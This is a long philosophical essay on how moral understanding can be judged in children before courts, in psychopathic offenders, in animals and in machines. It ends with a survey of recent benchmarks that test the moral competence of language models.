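A judge can get better evidence from what an offender did before anyone was assessing him than from his manner. Suppose two drivers have each injured a cyclist. One turned himself in before the police had a suspect, and can describe what the cyclist has been unable to do since. The other first mentions the cyclist in a statement his lawyer prepared. This evidence isn't conclusive, since the first driver may have expected the police to find him anyway. But this kind of evidence doesn't depend on facial expressions, and the second driver's lawyer can respond to it, which is hard to do with imponderable evidence such as tone and glance.

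### What a child knew

Criminal courts sometimes have to decide more directly whether someone knew that an act was wrong. At common law, a child under seven could not commit a crime. For children from seven to thirteen, courts presumed that they were incapable of crime, but the prosecution could try to prove otherwise. Lawyers call this presumption *doli incapax*, Latin for "incapable of wrong". Many places later raised the lower limit, and in New South Wales it was ten when the case described below arose.

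Courts once thought it fairly easy to prove that a child knew an act was wrong. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, reports that courts sentenced two boys, aged nine and ten, to death for killing their companions. One had hidden himself and the other had hidden the body, which Blackstone took to show that they could tell good from evil. But children also hide after lesser misdeeds, such as breaking a vase. Lord Lowry made a similar point about running away in *C v Director of Public Prosecutions* (1995), a British case about a twelve-year-old who ran from a motorcycle he had been interfering with. He noted that running away is usually ambiguous, because a child may run whether he has been naughty or wicked.

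The High Court of Australia considered the presumption in *RP v The Queen* (2016). RP was about eleven and a half when he committed sexual offences against his younger half-brother. The trial judge inferred that RP had known his acts were seriously wrong, because RP had used force when no adult was present and had told his half-brother not to say anything.

The High Court unanimously overturned the convictions. The main judgment holds that the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the child knew his conduct was seriously wrong in a moral sense, which is more than knowing that it was naughty. A court can't infer this knowledge merely from the act itself, however obviously wrong the act may be. RP's secrecy and use of force were consistent with knowing that he was being naughty. Other details suggested that someone had exposed him to sexual material or abused him, and there was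 little evidence about his upbringing to show what he had learned about such behaviour. Later reports assessed his intelligence as very low.

The rule guards against assuming that a child saw what an adult sees. An adult who hears about a terrible act feels how wrong it is and can hardly imagine that the child didn't. But if a child who doesn't understand could easily have done the same thing, the act can't show that this particular child understood.

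The High Court judges said the evidence can include the child's answers in a police interview, which may show what he knew. Teachers and relatives may also be able to describe how he was doing at school and what kind of home he grew up in. The closer a child is to ten, the stronger the evidence has to be. The judges also said that children more readily understand how serious an act is when it involves something they have experienced. For example, a boy whose bicycle has been stolen may understand theft long before he understands fraud.

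Much of this evidence is indirect. A good school report shows that a child is capable of learning that an act is wrong, but not that anyone taught him. It would be better evidence if a teacher had once stopped him from doing something similar, explained how it hurt the other child, and heard him put the explanation in his own words. But such evidence can also prejudice a judge, who may just conclude that a boy who has hurt someone before is a bad child. An assessment made years later, as in RP's case, can establish RP's general ability but not what he knew at eleven.

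A standard this high will acquit some children who knew they were doing wrong. Critics of the presumption object to this, especially on behalf of victims, and the British Parliament abolished the presumption in England and Wales in 1998. Defenders can reply that it is worse to convict a child who didn't know. The two sides disagree about which mistake to risk. Better evidence about children's understanding would reduce both mistakes, but it wouldn't settle that disagreement.

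The child also needn't understand, in Hills's sense, *why* his act is wrong. A ten-year-old may know that setting fire to a house is seriously wrong because his grandmother told him so and he trusts her. That could be enough to rebut the presumption, even though he has only deferred to her. Courts have good reason not to ask for more, since many adults would struggle to explain their moral beliefs.

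### Sorting wrongs

Psychologists test for something close to the difference between "seriously wrong" and "naughty". Elliot Turiel and his colleagues distinguish moral wrongs, such as hitting another child, from conventional ones, such as talking in class. They ask children whether the act would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it. From about the age of three or four, children tend to say that talking would then be all right but hitting would not. They also tend to consider hitting more serious, and to say that it is wrong because it hurts someone, whereas talking is wrong because it is against the rules.

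For *A Cognitive Developmental Approach to Morality* (1995), the British psychologist James Blair gave this test to ten psychopathic offenders in secure psychiatric hospitals and ten other patients there. Clinicians diagnose psychopathy with a checklist that covers traits such as callousness, habitual lying and impulsiveness. Blair told both groups stories about children who broke moral or conventional rules at school. He asked whether each act was all right, how serious it was and why it was wrong, and then asked them to suppose that the teacher had allowed it.

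Unlike the other patients, the psychopathic patients didn't draw the usual distinction between hitting and talking in class. They said that both would be wrong even if the teacher allowed them, whereas Blair had expected them to say that a teacher could permit either. The psychopathic patients were also less likely than the others to mention the victim's welfare when explaining why an act was wrong.

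Blair suggested that these patients wanted to show that they had reformed, and that they condemned too much because they couldn't tell the two kinds of rule apart. But a patient who could tell them apart might also condemn everything to be safe, because he hoped to leave the secure hospital, and then his answers wouldn't show what he understood.

Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl removed this incentive in *Can Psychopathic Offenders Discern Moral Wrongs?* (2012). They gave 109 prisoners with varying levels of psychopathy a list of acts, and told them that people would generally consider half of the acts wrong even if there were no rules against them. The prisoners had to identify that half. Condemning every act no longer helped, because anyone who did so would get half the answers wrong.

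Prisoners with higher total psychopathy scores did no worse than the others, though some components of the score predicted performance, as did IQ. Aharoni and his colleagues concluded that there wasn't enough evidence to say that psychopathic people can't know what is morally wrong. This cautious conclusion seems right. Their sample was much larger than Blair's, and Blair's main result has a plausible alternative explanation, but failing to find a relationship between total score and performance doesn't prove that there isn't one.

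The forced choice also changed what the test measures. Once the prisoners knew that half of the acts were generally considered wrong regardless of the rules, they could succeed by working out which acts other people condemn most strongly. A man who thinks morality is nonsense could do this, just as an atheist can say which acts a church regards as sins. Blair's version comes closer to measuring what people themselves think, but it gives them more reason to hide their views.

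Blair's psychopathic patients seldom mentioned victims, and this finding is the hardest to explain away. A patient who wanted to look reformed should have talked about victims more. Perhaps he didn't know that this would impress anyone, but that would also suggest he had missed something. Still, there were only ten of these patients, and people don't always state the reasons they act on.

The test may also separate moral from conventional wrongs too sharply. Daniel Kelly and colleagues (2007) asked adults about harmful acts less familiar to schoolchildren, such as whipping a sailor for being drunk on duty. Participants were more willing to accept the whipping if it took place centuries ago, when it was legal and customary, or if the officer's superiors had approved it. Someone who answers this way has let rules and customs affect a judgment about harm, but it would be rash to conclude that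 he can't tell right from wrong.

Sorting wrongs correctly shows some moral understanding. A child who says that hitting would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it has recognised that the teacher's permission isn't what matters. Recognising that an act can be wrong whatever the rules say is also part of what the nurse understands when she says that the hospital should tell the patient, whether or not a policy requires it. Asking whether hitting would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it is a better test than asking whether hitting is wrong, because a child who has only learned the school rules would answer the second question correctly.

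But someone could pass most versions of the test with a rough rule such as "it's a moral wrong if somebody gets hurt". That rule would fail with the wrong dose, because the patient came to no harm, and with a dentist, who hurts people every day and usually does nothing wrong. Harder examples like these would tell us more, though we would still have to ask for reasons.

Dishaw's hedge fund manager would sort every act on the list correctly. A psychopathic offender might likewise know which acts are wrong without seeing why that should affect what he does. Dishaw would say such an offender lacks a central part of moral understanding, even though he passes the test.

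Sorting also doesn't show what someone would notice unprompted, because the experimenter has already picked out the acts. The hospital's administrator might sort deceptive acts correctly and still read "a medication event with no adverse outcome" on a form without seeing that the hospital had deceived anyone.

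## Can the criteria be applied to animals and machines at all?

Everyone at the hospital meeting could speak, and each had a face, a career and patients to remember. Animals and machines give us only part of this evidence. An elephant can rush to help another and seem distressed when it fails, but it can't say why it helped. If the chair describes the wrong dose to a chatbot, the chatbot may write that the patient is entitled to know what the hospital did to her, and explain this better than the nurse could, but it has no face to read and has never had to own up to a mistake.

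### Animals that show concern

In 2003, researchers in Kenya watched an elephant called Eleanor collapse. Grace, an elephant from another family, hurried over and used her tusks to lift Eleanor back onto her feet. When Eleanor fell again, Grace kept calling and pushing her, and stayed with her for at least another hour.

The philosopher Mark Rowlands argues in *Can Animals Be Moral?* (2012) that some animals act for moral reasons. On his view, an animal does so when another's distress moves it to help. Its concern is already a response to the distress as something bad, so it doesn't also need the thought that suffering is bad or that it ought to help. Rowlands compares such an animal to a man he bases on Prince Myshkin, the kind-hearted hero of Dostoevsky's *The Idiot*. This man reliably feels compassion when he should and acts on it, but never asks whether his feelings are right. It would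 be odd to say his kindness had nothing to do with morality. Arpaly similarly gives Huckleberry Finn credit for responding to Jim as a person, although Huck never concludes that helping Jim is right.

Rowlands doesn't hold animals responsible for what they do. He calls a creature that can act for moral reasons a moral subject, and keeps the term "moral agent" for one we can praise or blame.

The main objection comes from philosophers in the Kantian tradition, such as Christine Korsgaard. They argue that a person who feels like helping can ask whether the feeling is a good reason to act, but an animal can't and so acts on its strongest impulse. Grace would then have no more control over her concern than over her hunger, and it would make no sense to say that she ought to have helped.

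Rowlands replies that stepping back only adds another mental process. If Grace's feelings control her, we need to know why a person's thoughts about his feelings don't control him in the same way. Further thoughts about those thoughts raise the same question. This is a good reply to the claim that reflection creates control. But people also discover through reflection that their compassion has misled them, and an animal that can't reflect can't correct itself this way.

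It is also hard to know why an animal acted as it did. In experiments that Jules Masserman and colleagues reported in 1964, rhesus monkeys could get food by pulling a chain that also gave another monkey an electric shock. Most of them avoided the chain, and one stopped pulling chains altogether for twelve days. Perhaps they minded the other monkey's pain, or perhaps they just hated the screaming. An experimenter can't ask them, but she can change the case, as the chair did with the lawyer. She could give the monkey a door that shuts out the sight and sound of the other one. If it closed the door and went back to pulling the chain, its own discomfort would explain why it had stopped.

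We can therefore test for an operative reason without speech. But an animal that passed would show only a little of what the nurse understands. It couldn't explain anything, so it would lack most of Hills's six abilities. Sliwa's Julie can't explain much either, but she responds to unfairness and broken promises as well as to distress. The patient who got the wrong dose was neither in pain nor upset, so nothing would have prompted compassion like Grace's.

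### Sparrow's case against moral machines

Wittgenstein remarked that we can say something has sensations, sees or is blind only if it is a living human being or behaves like one. Grace behaves enough like a worried person for us to describe her as worried. The philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks we can't extend our moral concepts to machines in this way, however well they talk.

*Why machines cannot be moral* (Sparrow, 2021) describes Adam, whose father, Zack, is in a coma. If the doctors do everything they can, Zack will probably live for another decade in poorer health. If they don't, he will probably die, and his organs could save three people. Zack is a utilitarian philosopher who has often put his own family first, and he has left no instructions. Adam downloads an app that predicts what a panel of ethics experts would advise. He does what it suggests and sleeps well that night.

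Sparrow compares Adam with Brian, who uses an app to work out his mortgage payments, and Charles, who takes a good mechanic's advice about his car. If the advice is wrong, Brian and Charles can console themselves that they asked a reliable source. Adam can't, because any remorse he feels will be about his own decision. Howell's users of Google Morals make us uneasy for similar reasons, but Sparrow explains the unease differently.

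Sparrow begins by claiming that moral dilemmas belong to particular people. Brian's sum has the same answer whoever does it, but nobody else can make Adam's decision for him, and Adam's character and history partly determine what he is deciding. Sparrow means that Adam will have to live with his choice, not that any answer is as good as another, since Adam can't make a choice right by approving of it. Sparrow thinks a machine won't have to live with its choice, because its life can't be ruined by guilt or transformed by forgiveness.

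Sparrow then argues that the weight of moral words depends on the speaker's life and demeanour. He takes this from Gaita's account of having "something to say". The same sentence can be profound when it comes from someone who has lived by it and banal when it is printed on a tea towel. A machine hasn't lived in a way that could show it knows what is at stake for Adam, and it lacks the face and voice that would show whether it was serious. Its advice may still help Adam think about the question, but only as a book would.

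His last claim is that we can call remorse real only where we could recognise false remorse. If a careless driver says he is sorry, his face and tone help us to tell remorse from annoyance at the trouble he is in. In an earlier paper, *The Turing Triage Test*, Sparrow imagines a machine that looks like a filing cabinet with rows of lights. The engineer who built it tells us which patterns mean pain and which mean happiness, and we try to treat it well. Then she tells us that she was reading the wrong manual and that the patterns mean something else. We now have to wonder whether she is right this time, and whether the machine feels anything at all. Sparrow thinks that no further study of its behaviour or wiring could tell us.

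He adds that giving the machine a lifelike face wouldn't help, because we would know that somebody had designed it. When a person has burnt his hand, we usually see that he is in pain rather than work it out from the evidence, and we need a special reason to doubt it.

Sparrow concludes that machines are neither wise nor foolish, because we can't distinguish a wise machine from a foolish one, and neither word applies where we can't draw this distinction. In 2021 he allowed that a machine might be an exception if it had an expressive enough body and lived alongside us, but he suspected that it would then be unclear whether it was a machine.

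### Hal's advice

Gogoshin (2023), in *On the Possibility of Moral Machines*, agrees with Sparrow that ethics is more than a set of rules, but changes Adam's story to produce the opposite intuition. In this version, Adam has had an AI companion called Hal for so long that Hal can predict most of his choices. Adam is too distressed to decide, time is running out, and he is about to toss a coin. Adam knows his father best and Hal knows Adam best, so Adam asks Hal what someone with his values would do. He accepts that the decision is still his.

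Most of us would be slower to criticise this Adam. But Hal has only predicted what Adam would choose, and Adam could choose badly. Howell's man with amnesia would be in a similar position if he readopted his old view of abortion. Gogoshin accepts that Hal may have no values of its own and that good advice to Adam wouldn't make Hal an ethical expert.

Gogoshin's other replies are more effective. People usually do wrong because they are selfish, impulsive or inattentive, not because they face a dilemma they can't solve. A machine might follow its own advice more easily than we follow ours. Remorse and empathy may well be how people learn to notice what matters and act on it, but that doesn't show that every agent needs them to do so. Someone can even read a message on a tea towel, think about it and decide to live by it without knowing who wrote it.

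Sparrow's first two claims are also less relevant to understanding than they seem. A nurse on Zack's ward could understand why Adam's choice is hard, although it isn't her choice and she will never have to live with it. A surgeon who has hidden his own mistake may understand honesty without having the authority to lecture on it. A machine with no dilemmas of its own and no moral authority could likewise understand why an act is wrong. Any argument Sparrow has against this must come from his claim about telling the real thing from the false.

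### Does understanding require feeling?

Another argument against machines concerns what they feel, whether or not we could find out. In philosophy, a "zombie" is an imaginary creature that behaves exactly like a human being but has no experiences. In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) imagines one that gives to charity and protects the vulnerable but has never felt pleasure, pain or guilt. She argues that it wouldn't be a moral agent, and that algorithms aren't either, because nobody can understand what it means to hurt someone without having felt pain.

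Véliz accepts that someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour, because they have felt other pains. A creature that has never felt anything has no such experience to draw on. If you ask the zombie to stop standing on your foot because it hurts, it will move, but Véliz doubts that it moves for the reason you gave. Similarly, if a robot offers to carry a stranger's heavy shopping, she thinks it is only carrying out an instruction, and the stranger's aching arms are not a reason for it.

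Véliz expects this to cause mistakes. A programmer might tell a machine to avoid making people cry, as a substitute for not making them suffer. The machine would then wrongly avoid vaccinating a child who needs it, and an exception for vaccinations wouldn't cover the next case. She also worries that if we blame algorithms, the people who built them will escape blame. That is a good reason not to hold machines responsible, but it isn't evidence about whether they understand anything.

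In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) argues that a being with no feelings or experiences could still be a moral agent. She takes four capacities that moral agency seems to require and asks whether each depends on consciousness.

One criterion is the capacity to act, which on standard accounts requires beliefs, desires and intentions. These needn't feel like anything. Kaitlyn takes her passport to Zurich because she believes that Switzerland is a country, but having that belief doesn't feel like anything to her.

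Another criterion is having moral concepts. Only someone who has felt pain knows what it is like, but we also use other knowledge when we think about other people's pain. We know that they want it to stop, that it changes how they behave, and that causing it is bad. Semler thinks this other knowledge is enough to work out what we owe them.

A moral agent must also respond to moral reasons. In Semler's example, Aleks can take a short route home that would injure a bystander or a longer one that would injure nobody. He has to recognize that the short route would injure someone, count that against it, and be ready to choose differently if the facts change. People often feel moved by such a reason, but they can also act on it when they feel nothing or when their feelings favor the other choice.

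For the last capacity, moral understanding, Semler uses Hills's six abilities. Following an explanation or recognising the same reason in a new case takes reasoning, and she sees nothing in either that requires feeling. Sliwa thinks first-hand experience deepens moral understanding, but Semler points out that on Sliwa's account people can also acquire it in other ways.

Semler also doubts that we understand other people's suffering by extrapolating from our own. Someone who has been sad can't claim on that basis to understand depression. And we can see why it is wrong to hurt an octopus, though we have no idea what its suffering is like. She admits that everyone in these examples has felt something. She also accepts that her claim is partly speculative, since we know of no being that has moral understanding without consciousness. But she thinks her opponents have to explain why moral understanding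 requires some experience of pain.

The octopus is a better case for Véliz, because a person who had never felt pain might know that the octopus was trying to get away and still not see why this mattered so much. The undisclosed dose is a better case for Semler. It didn't hurt the patient, and it is hard to see how remembering a toothache would help us understand why she was entitled to the truth. Véliz could answer that entitlements matter only to creatures that care how their lives go. But the patient does care, and a machine could know this. Véliz and Semler disagree about whether the machine must also care about something itself to understand the situation.

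The human being most like Semler's agent is Howell's Urkel, who learned on authority that unnecessary pain is bad and could explain everything that follows from this. Howell thought that Urkel understood but was still seriously deficient. The same seems true of Semler's agent, if it also uses what it knows to decide what to do, as Dishaw requires.

### Can a machine give a reason?

Semler describes an agent that can explain why its act was wrong, which assumes that a machine can state a reason. Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that it can't. They rely on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that a speaker who asserts something may have to answer for it. Someone who says that a pipe is pure copper is committed to the claim that it conducts electricity, can't also say that it is aluminium, and must justify the statement to anyone who asks. Most people who write about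 the ethics of AI agree that machines can't be morally responsible for anything. Sparrow and Flenady conclude that, if this is right, machines can't assert anything either.

They compare a machine's output to the squawk of a parrot that has learned to say "That is red!" whenever it sees something red. We can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, as we could from a light sensor, but the parrot hasn't told us so. A machine's output becomes testimony only when a person vouches for it. The "testimony gap" arises because there may be nobody who can check the output they are vouching for, and anyone who does vouch for it is answerable if it is wrong.

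If machines can't offer reasons, one of the main criteria of understanding can't be applied to them. For example, "she is entitled to know" couldn't be a chatbot's stated reason.

One of Brandom's own examples suggests that understanding doesn't depend on being accountable. A two-year-old walks into a room and announces that the house is on fire, but isn't about to grab a favourite toy and run. The child doesn't grasp what the words mean because the child doesn't see what follows from them, not because nobody could blame the child. An eight-year-old who says the same thing and runs for the door has told us that the house is on fire, though no court would hold her responsible for a crime. Sparrow and Flenady could reply that we do hold her to account in smaller ways, such as scolding her if she was joking. But we would know that she understood her words before we decided whether to scold her.

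They observe that ChatGPT can report that a red thing isn't green but can't stop at a red light or take responsibility for failing to stop. Driverless cars do stop at red lights, so the argument has to rest on responsibility. It is a good argument about who must answer for what a machine produces. If a chatbot drafts the hospital's letter to the patient, she still needs a person to take responsibility for it. But the argument doesn't prove that the chatbot has failed to understand why she should receive a letter.

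### Judging machines by how they perform

Some philosophers have tried to avoid these disputes by testing what machines do. In 1950, the mathematician Alan Turing proposed accepting that a machine can think if people who converse with it in writing can't tell it from a human. Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser suggested a moral version of this test in 2000. Judges discuss moral questions with a hidden person and a hidden machine, and the machine passes if the judges identify it no more often than they would by guessing.

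Allen, Varner and Zinser saw that this favours whoever talks well, which is also a problem with Kohlberg's interviews. They therefore considered a second version, in which judges read descriptions of what a person and a machine did and say which acted less morally. The machine passes if the judges don't choose it more often than the person. A machine doesn't fail this version for behaving noticeably better than people, but the standard may be too low, because people often behave badly.

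In *Against the Moral Turing Test* (2016), Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz object that any moral Turing test rewards imitation. A machine could pass by working out what a person would say, even if that answer is bad, and it might do better by copying our excuses than by reasoning well. They would prefer engineers to verify how a machine reaches its decisions, and to design it so that its reasoning can be inspected and reliably predicts what it will do.

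Their objection is right about ordinary questions. A machine that has learned from an enormous amount of human writing could repeat the usual answer to a question about medical errors, much as Wittgenstein's man recited his Russian sentence. The objection is weaker for cases nobody has written about, because the machine would have to work out which features would matter to a thoughtful person. As with the manager's caring manner, keeping up the imitation for long would take some understanding. Verifying the machine's reasoning would be better evidence than good answers to new cases or a long imitation, but this is hard with language models because engineers don't write the models' reasoning step by step.

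Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, responds to this difficulty by setting aside the question of understanding. He assumes that language models have none and proposes ten criteria for deciding whether they behave well enough to use. These include whether a system's behaviour fits widely accepted moral principles, whether it adjusts to the details of a situation, whether people can correct it, and whether it keeps to its values under pressure. Brophy also wants a system to give reasons that people can follow and assess, but those reasons need not be the ones that produced the decision. He calls this "sound confabulation".

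This is sensible for some purposes. Passengers on a driverless bus, one of Brophy's examples, mainly need it to behave well. But the hospital's lawyer would meet the standard for reasons by saying that the patient is entitled to the truth, even though he is really thinking about a lawsuit. The chair needs to know his actual reason to predict what he will say about a patient who can't sue. People who want to rely on a machine in new situations have the same need, whether or not they care about understanding for its own sake.

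### No understanding, or no grounds for attributing it?

Sparrow's claim about real and false remorse is most persuasive for concepts that we apply mainly by looking at faces and bodies. If nothing the filing cabinet did could count as showing whether its remorse was real or fake, it is unclear what anyone would mean by saying that it felt remorse.

Moral understanding is different, because many of its criteria don't involve a face. Suppose two chatbots both write that the patient is entitled to know about the dose. The chair adds that the patient signed a statement asking not to hear about harmless mistakes. One chatbot changes its answer and explains why, and the other repeats its first answer. The chair then presents further cases, such as the trainee surgeon whose operation went perfectly. The first chatbot might still fail on a later case and turn out to have understood much less than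 it seemed to. So we can conceive of false moral understanding in a machine, which Sparrow requires before we can call any machine's moral understanding real.

The story of the wrong manual also applies less well to a chatbot. The cabinet's lights mean whatever the manual says, whereas a chatbot uses words that already have a meaning. If an engineer told us that this chatbot writes "she is entitled to know" only when there is a risk of a lawsuit, we could test that by removing the risk and seeing what it wrote. We can even judge a chatbot's manner, since the kind of manner that matters most can show in a letter.

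Graff (2024) makes a more careful argument, which is harder to answer. He asks whether a machine could reliably make the right moral decisions even if it isn't a full moral agent. He thinks this takes the kind of moral perception that McDowell describes, which nobody can write down as rules, so a machine that follows fixed rules will miss things. For example, if an elderly patient refuses his medicine, whether a care robot should tell his family depends on what he is capable of deciding and how overbearing they are, and fixed rules can't cover all the ways a family can be overbearing.

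A machine that learns from examples avoids this problem but has another. Graff imagines a care robot that learns to stop a forgetful patient from buying food containing gluten, which would make him ill. It gets every case right until a shop starts selling gluten-free bread. The robot stops him from buying that too, because it has learned only to recognise things shaped like bread. Real image-recognition systems can make stranger mistakes. One may correctly label a photograph of a panda, then label it a gibbon after a change so small that people see no meaningful difference.

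These systems resemble Wittgenstein's pupil, who adds 2 correctly until he reaches 1000 and then writes 1004. We seldom worry that a human pupil will do this, because he shares our biology and had a similar upbringing. For the same reason, we can infer a lot from a few good answers by the nurse about how she will handle the next case. We can infer less from the same answers by a machine, which has no such background. Graff claims that this undermines our criteria for establishing that a machine has learned to do the right thing, though he doesn't conclude that a machine could never learn to do it.

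He adds that we can correct people by asking them to imagine being in someone else's place, and that their reaction gives us some reason to expect better of them. He thought we couldn't do this with a neural network. People now often make such requests of chatbots and get apt replies, so part of the contrast between people and neural networks no longer holds. But a chatbot's "I see your point" may show only that it has learned what people say when somebody corrects them, so we would have to see whether it did better in the next case.

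Graff's argument therefore gives us reason to ask more of a machine than of the nurse. Good answers in familiar cases are weak evidence that a machine understands, since it may have come across thousands of similar ones, and good answers in unfamiliar cases are stronger evidence. But something may still understand even when we lose our usual grounds for saying so. The autistic doctor's patients can still judge him by his answers. The gap is much wider with a machine, and we may have to suspend judgment for longer, but Sparrow needs a further argument to conclude that no machine could understand.

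In the meantime, Graff suggests using machines for moral decisions only where we can largely do without moral perception. His example is triage after a disaster, when there isn't enough treatment for everyone. Many countries already use checklists for this, partly because they don't want the outcome to depend on one doctor's intuitions. He contrasts it with a scandal in the Netherlands, where the tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud between 2004 and 2019. Most had made innocent mistakes on their paperwork. Several politicians and journalists partly blamed the reliance on checklists and algorithms, which left officials too little freedom to look at each family's case and tell a confused parent from a dishonest one.

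## How do language models fare when their reasons are tested?

A language model is a computer program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict which words come next, and usually trained further to answer questions. A recent model would very probably give both the right answer about the wrong dose and the right reason for it. Familiar questions like this prove little, so researchers have looked for harder tests.

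*A Roadmap for Evaluating Moral Competence in Large Language Models*, by Haas, Bridgers and colleagues (*Nature*, February 2026), describes the obstacles such tests have to overcome. It distinguishes moral performance, which is producing appropriate moral responses, from moral competence, which is producing them because of the morally relevant considerations. Joshua May, a philosopher and co-author, told his university's magazine, UAB Reporter (2026), that it is possible to perform well without understanding.

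### Three problems and two kinds of test

According to *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), a model may imitate the surface of moral reasoning while lacking any stable commitments. Haas and colleagues call this the facsimile problem. The model's training text includes most of the dilemmas that philosophers and psychologists have invented, along with commentary on them. A good answer about Heinz and the druggist may therefore only repeat that commentary.

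Another difficulty is that a moral decision depends on many considerations, and which ones matter varies with the context. Lying to your spouse is usually wrong, but lying to keep a surprise party secret usually isn't, and the day of the week makes no difference. A competent model has to recognize which changes matter. Haas and colleagues also report that some models gave opposite answers to the same question when researchers asked for a short reply instead of offering multiple-choice options, though the format should not affect the answer.

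The third problem is that moral standards differ between societies. People in many countries may use the same model, including in hospitals where the family hears bad news before the patient does. Haas and colleagues don't think a cleverer test can solve this, and suggest that researchers around the world may need to develop separate tests for different cultures.

For the first two problems they propose two kinds of test. The first is meant to confirm that a model responds to the right things. The tester takes a case such as the lie to a spouse and changes one detail at a time, some relevant and some not. The model's verdict should change if the lie protects a surprise party, but not if the lie is simply told on a Tuesday instead. The chair tested the lawyer in much the same way.

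The other kind is adversarial. It uses a case that is unlikely to be in the training text, to catch a model that is only imitating. Tech Edition's *Google proposes a new method to test whether AI understands ethics* describes an example in which a man donates sperm to help his son have a child. This resembles incest because the child will be the genetic half-sibling of the man who raises it, but no relatives have slept together, and the child's genetic parents needn't be related. A model that condemns the plan as incest has reacted to the resemblance. A better answer might include asking whether the son's partner is happy with the idea and what the family will tell the child.

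Adversarial cases soon stop working as tests. People have now discussed the sperm donation case in print, so future models may train on those discussions, and researchers will have to keep inventing new cases. May doesn't think any current model is morally competent, though he thinks a future one might be.

### What most tests left out

In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that tested the ethics of language models. All but one asked for verdicts, but only 33 asked for a justification. Twenty-three examined whether a model could weigh the morally relevant features of a case, and three tested whether it could tell when it needed more information. In almost all the papers, the cases had already been reduced to the facts that mattered, so the models didn't have to pick those facts out, as the nurse did when she spotted one wrong number on a chart.

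Three-quarters of the papers scored the models against a reference answer, often the opinion of ordinary people recruited online. *Position: Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture* (2026) similarly argues that most tests measure how closely a model's values match people's, and few measure whether it can apply a moral principle to a case.

Snoswell and his colleagues would rather ask whether a verdict is reasonable and well argued, since reasonable people disagree about many dilemmas. Only ten of the papers did anything like this. Marking this way is harder, because someone still has to decide which verdicts are unreasonable.

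### Finding what matters in the noise

In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) divided moral competence into five tasks: listing the morally relevant features of a case, giving each one a weight, explaining why each one matters, reaching an overall judgment, and saying what further information would help. They tested six models from 2024 and early 2025 (GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3).

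In the first experiment, language models and members of the public responded to twelve cases from published research, and the researchers kept the best human answer to each case. Then 590 other people compared answers in pairs and chose the better one on each task. No model did significantly worse than the best human answers on any task, and GPT-4o did significantly better on four of the five. Its lead was modest. Even on listing relevant features, its best task, the estimates imply that raters would prefer its answer to the human one about 58 times in 100.

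For the second experiment, the researchers wrote twelve new cases and hid the relevant facts among irrelevant ones. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, a review by Kilov's own research group, reports that the new cases also avoided morally loaded words that might have hinted at the answer. Several models did significantly worse than people at identifying the relevant facts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had been slightly ahead of the humans in the first experiment, but in the second, raters would have preferred its list of features only about 41 times in 100.

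In the first experiment, four of the six models did better than the humans at saying what else they would want to know. The instructions told everyone to answer that question, so the result is weaker evidence of understanding than an unprompted question would be. The junior doctor's question about the patient's wishes counted in his favour because nobody had prompted it. A model that lists missing facts very well on request might still give a confident verdict without them when nobody asks.

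Newer models appear to handle distractions much better. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) tested eight models from 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20, on 1,000 cases. Each model listed the morally relevant features of a case, then did so again with a distraction. The distraction was a short emotional story before the case, extra details within it, or an unrelated conversation beforehand.

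The researchers compared each model's lists with and without the distraction, using a program that scores how similar two texts are in meaning, so nobody had to judge whether the lists were good. Lists for two unrelated cases scored about 0.61 on average. Lists for the same case, with and without the distraction, averaged between 0.80 and 0.86, depending on the model. A tiny older model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, did much worse. Under several kinds of distraction, its scores fell to about the level of unrelated cases or below, so the method can detect at least some failures.

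In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar, who co-wrote the study, says that moral sensitivity in written cases now "basically seems solved", but he allows that the test may have been too easy. His worry is well founded, because GPT-5.4 wrote the cases and the researchers kept those whose wording scored highest against a dictionary of morally loaded terms. Such wording gives a model much the same help that the earlier study left out of its hard cases. A model that does well when a story mentions betrayal might still overlook "a medication event with no adverse outcome".

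The scores are also averages, which can hide a serious omission. Suppose a model lists ten features of the hospital case. When noise is added, nine of them still have a close match, each scoring 0.85, but the model omits the patient's false belief about her treatment, and the nearest match for that feature scores only 0.60. The average is still 0.825, well within the range the models achieved, even though the model has omitted the feature that makes silence wrong. Kilov and his colleagues also acknowledge that a model could get a perfect score by giving the same generic answer every time.

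Even an accurate list of morally relevant features doesn't show that a model uses them to reach its verdict. The emotional stories in this study came from earlier work by Shaw and colleagues. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) reports that Shaw and colleagues found such irrelevant passages could shift models' moral judgments by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. The two studies needn't conflict, because one measured the features models list and the other measured their verdicts. A model could list the same features before and after a sad story and still reach a different verdict, which would be the more serious failure by Dishaw's standard.

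### Marking the reasoning

Kohlberg's interviewers scored the reasons people gave for their verdicts, and Chiu, Lee and colleagues' *MoReBench* (2025) does something similar for language models. In some of its 1,000 dilemmas, a person wants advice, for example on whether to force down an unappealing meal that a friend cooked to show they care. In others, the model itself must decide what to do, such as whether to bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children.

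Fifty-three people with a background in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for marking the answers, about 23 for each dilemma. Each criterion covers one point and has a weight, from +3 for something essential to −3 for a critical fault. In the hospital case, an answer might earn three points for mentioning that the patient thinks her treatment went as planned and two for explaining why the lack of harm doesn't settle the matter, but lose three for suggesting that somebody alter the chart. Another language model checks which criteria each answer meets.

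The scores don't seem to depend on which conclusion an argument reaches. When experts wrote good arguments for opposite conclusions on 30 of the dilemmas, the two sets scored about the same.

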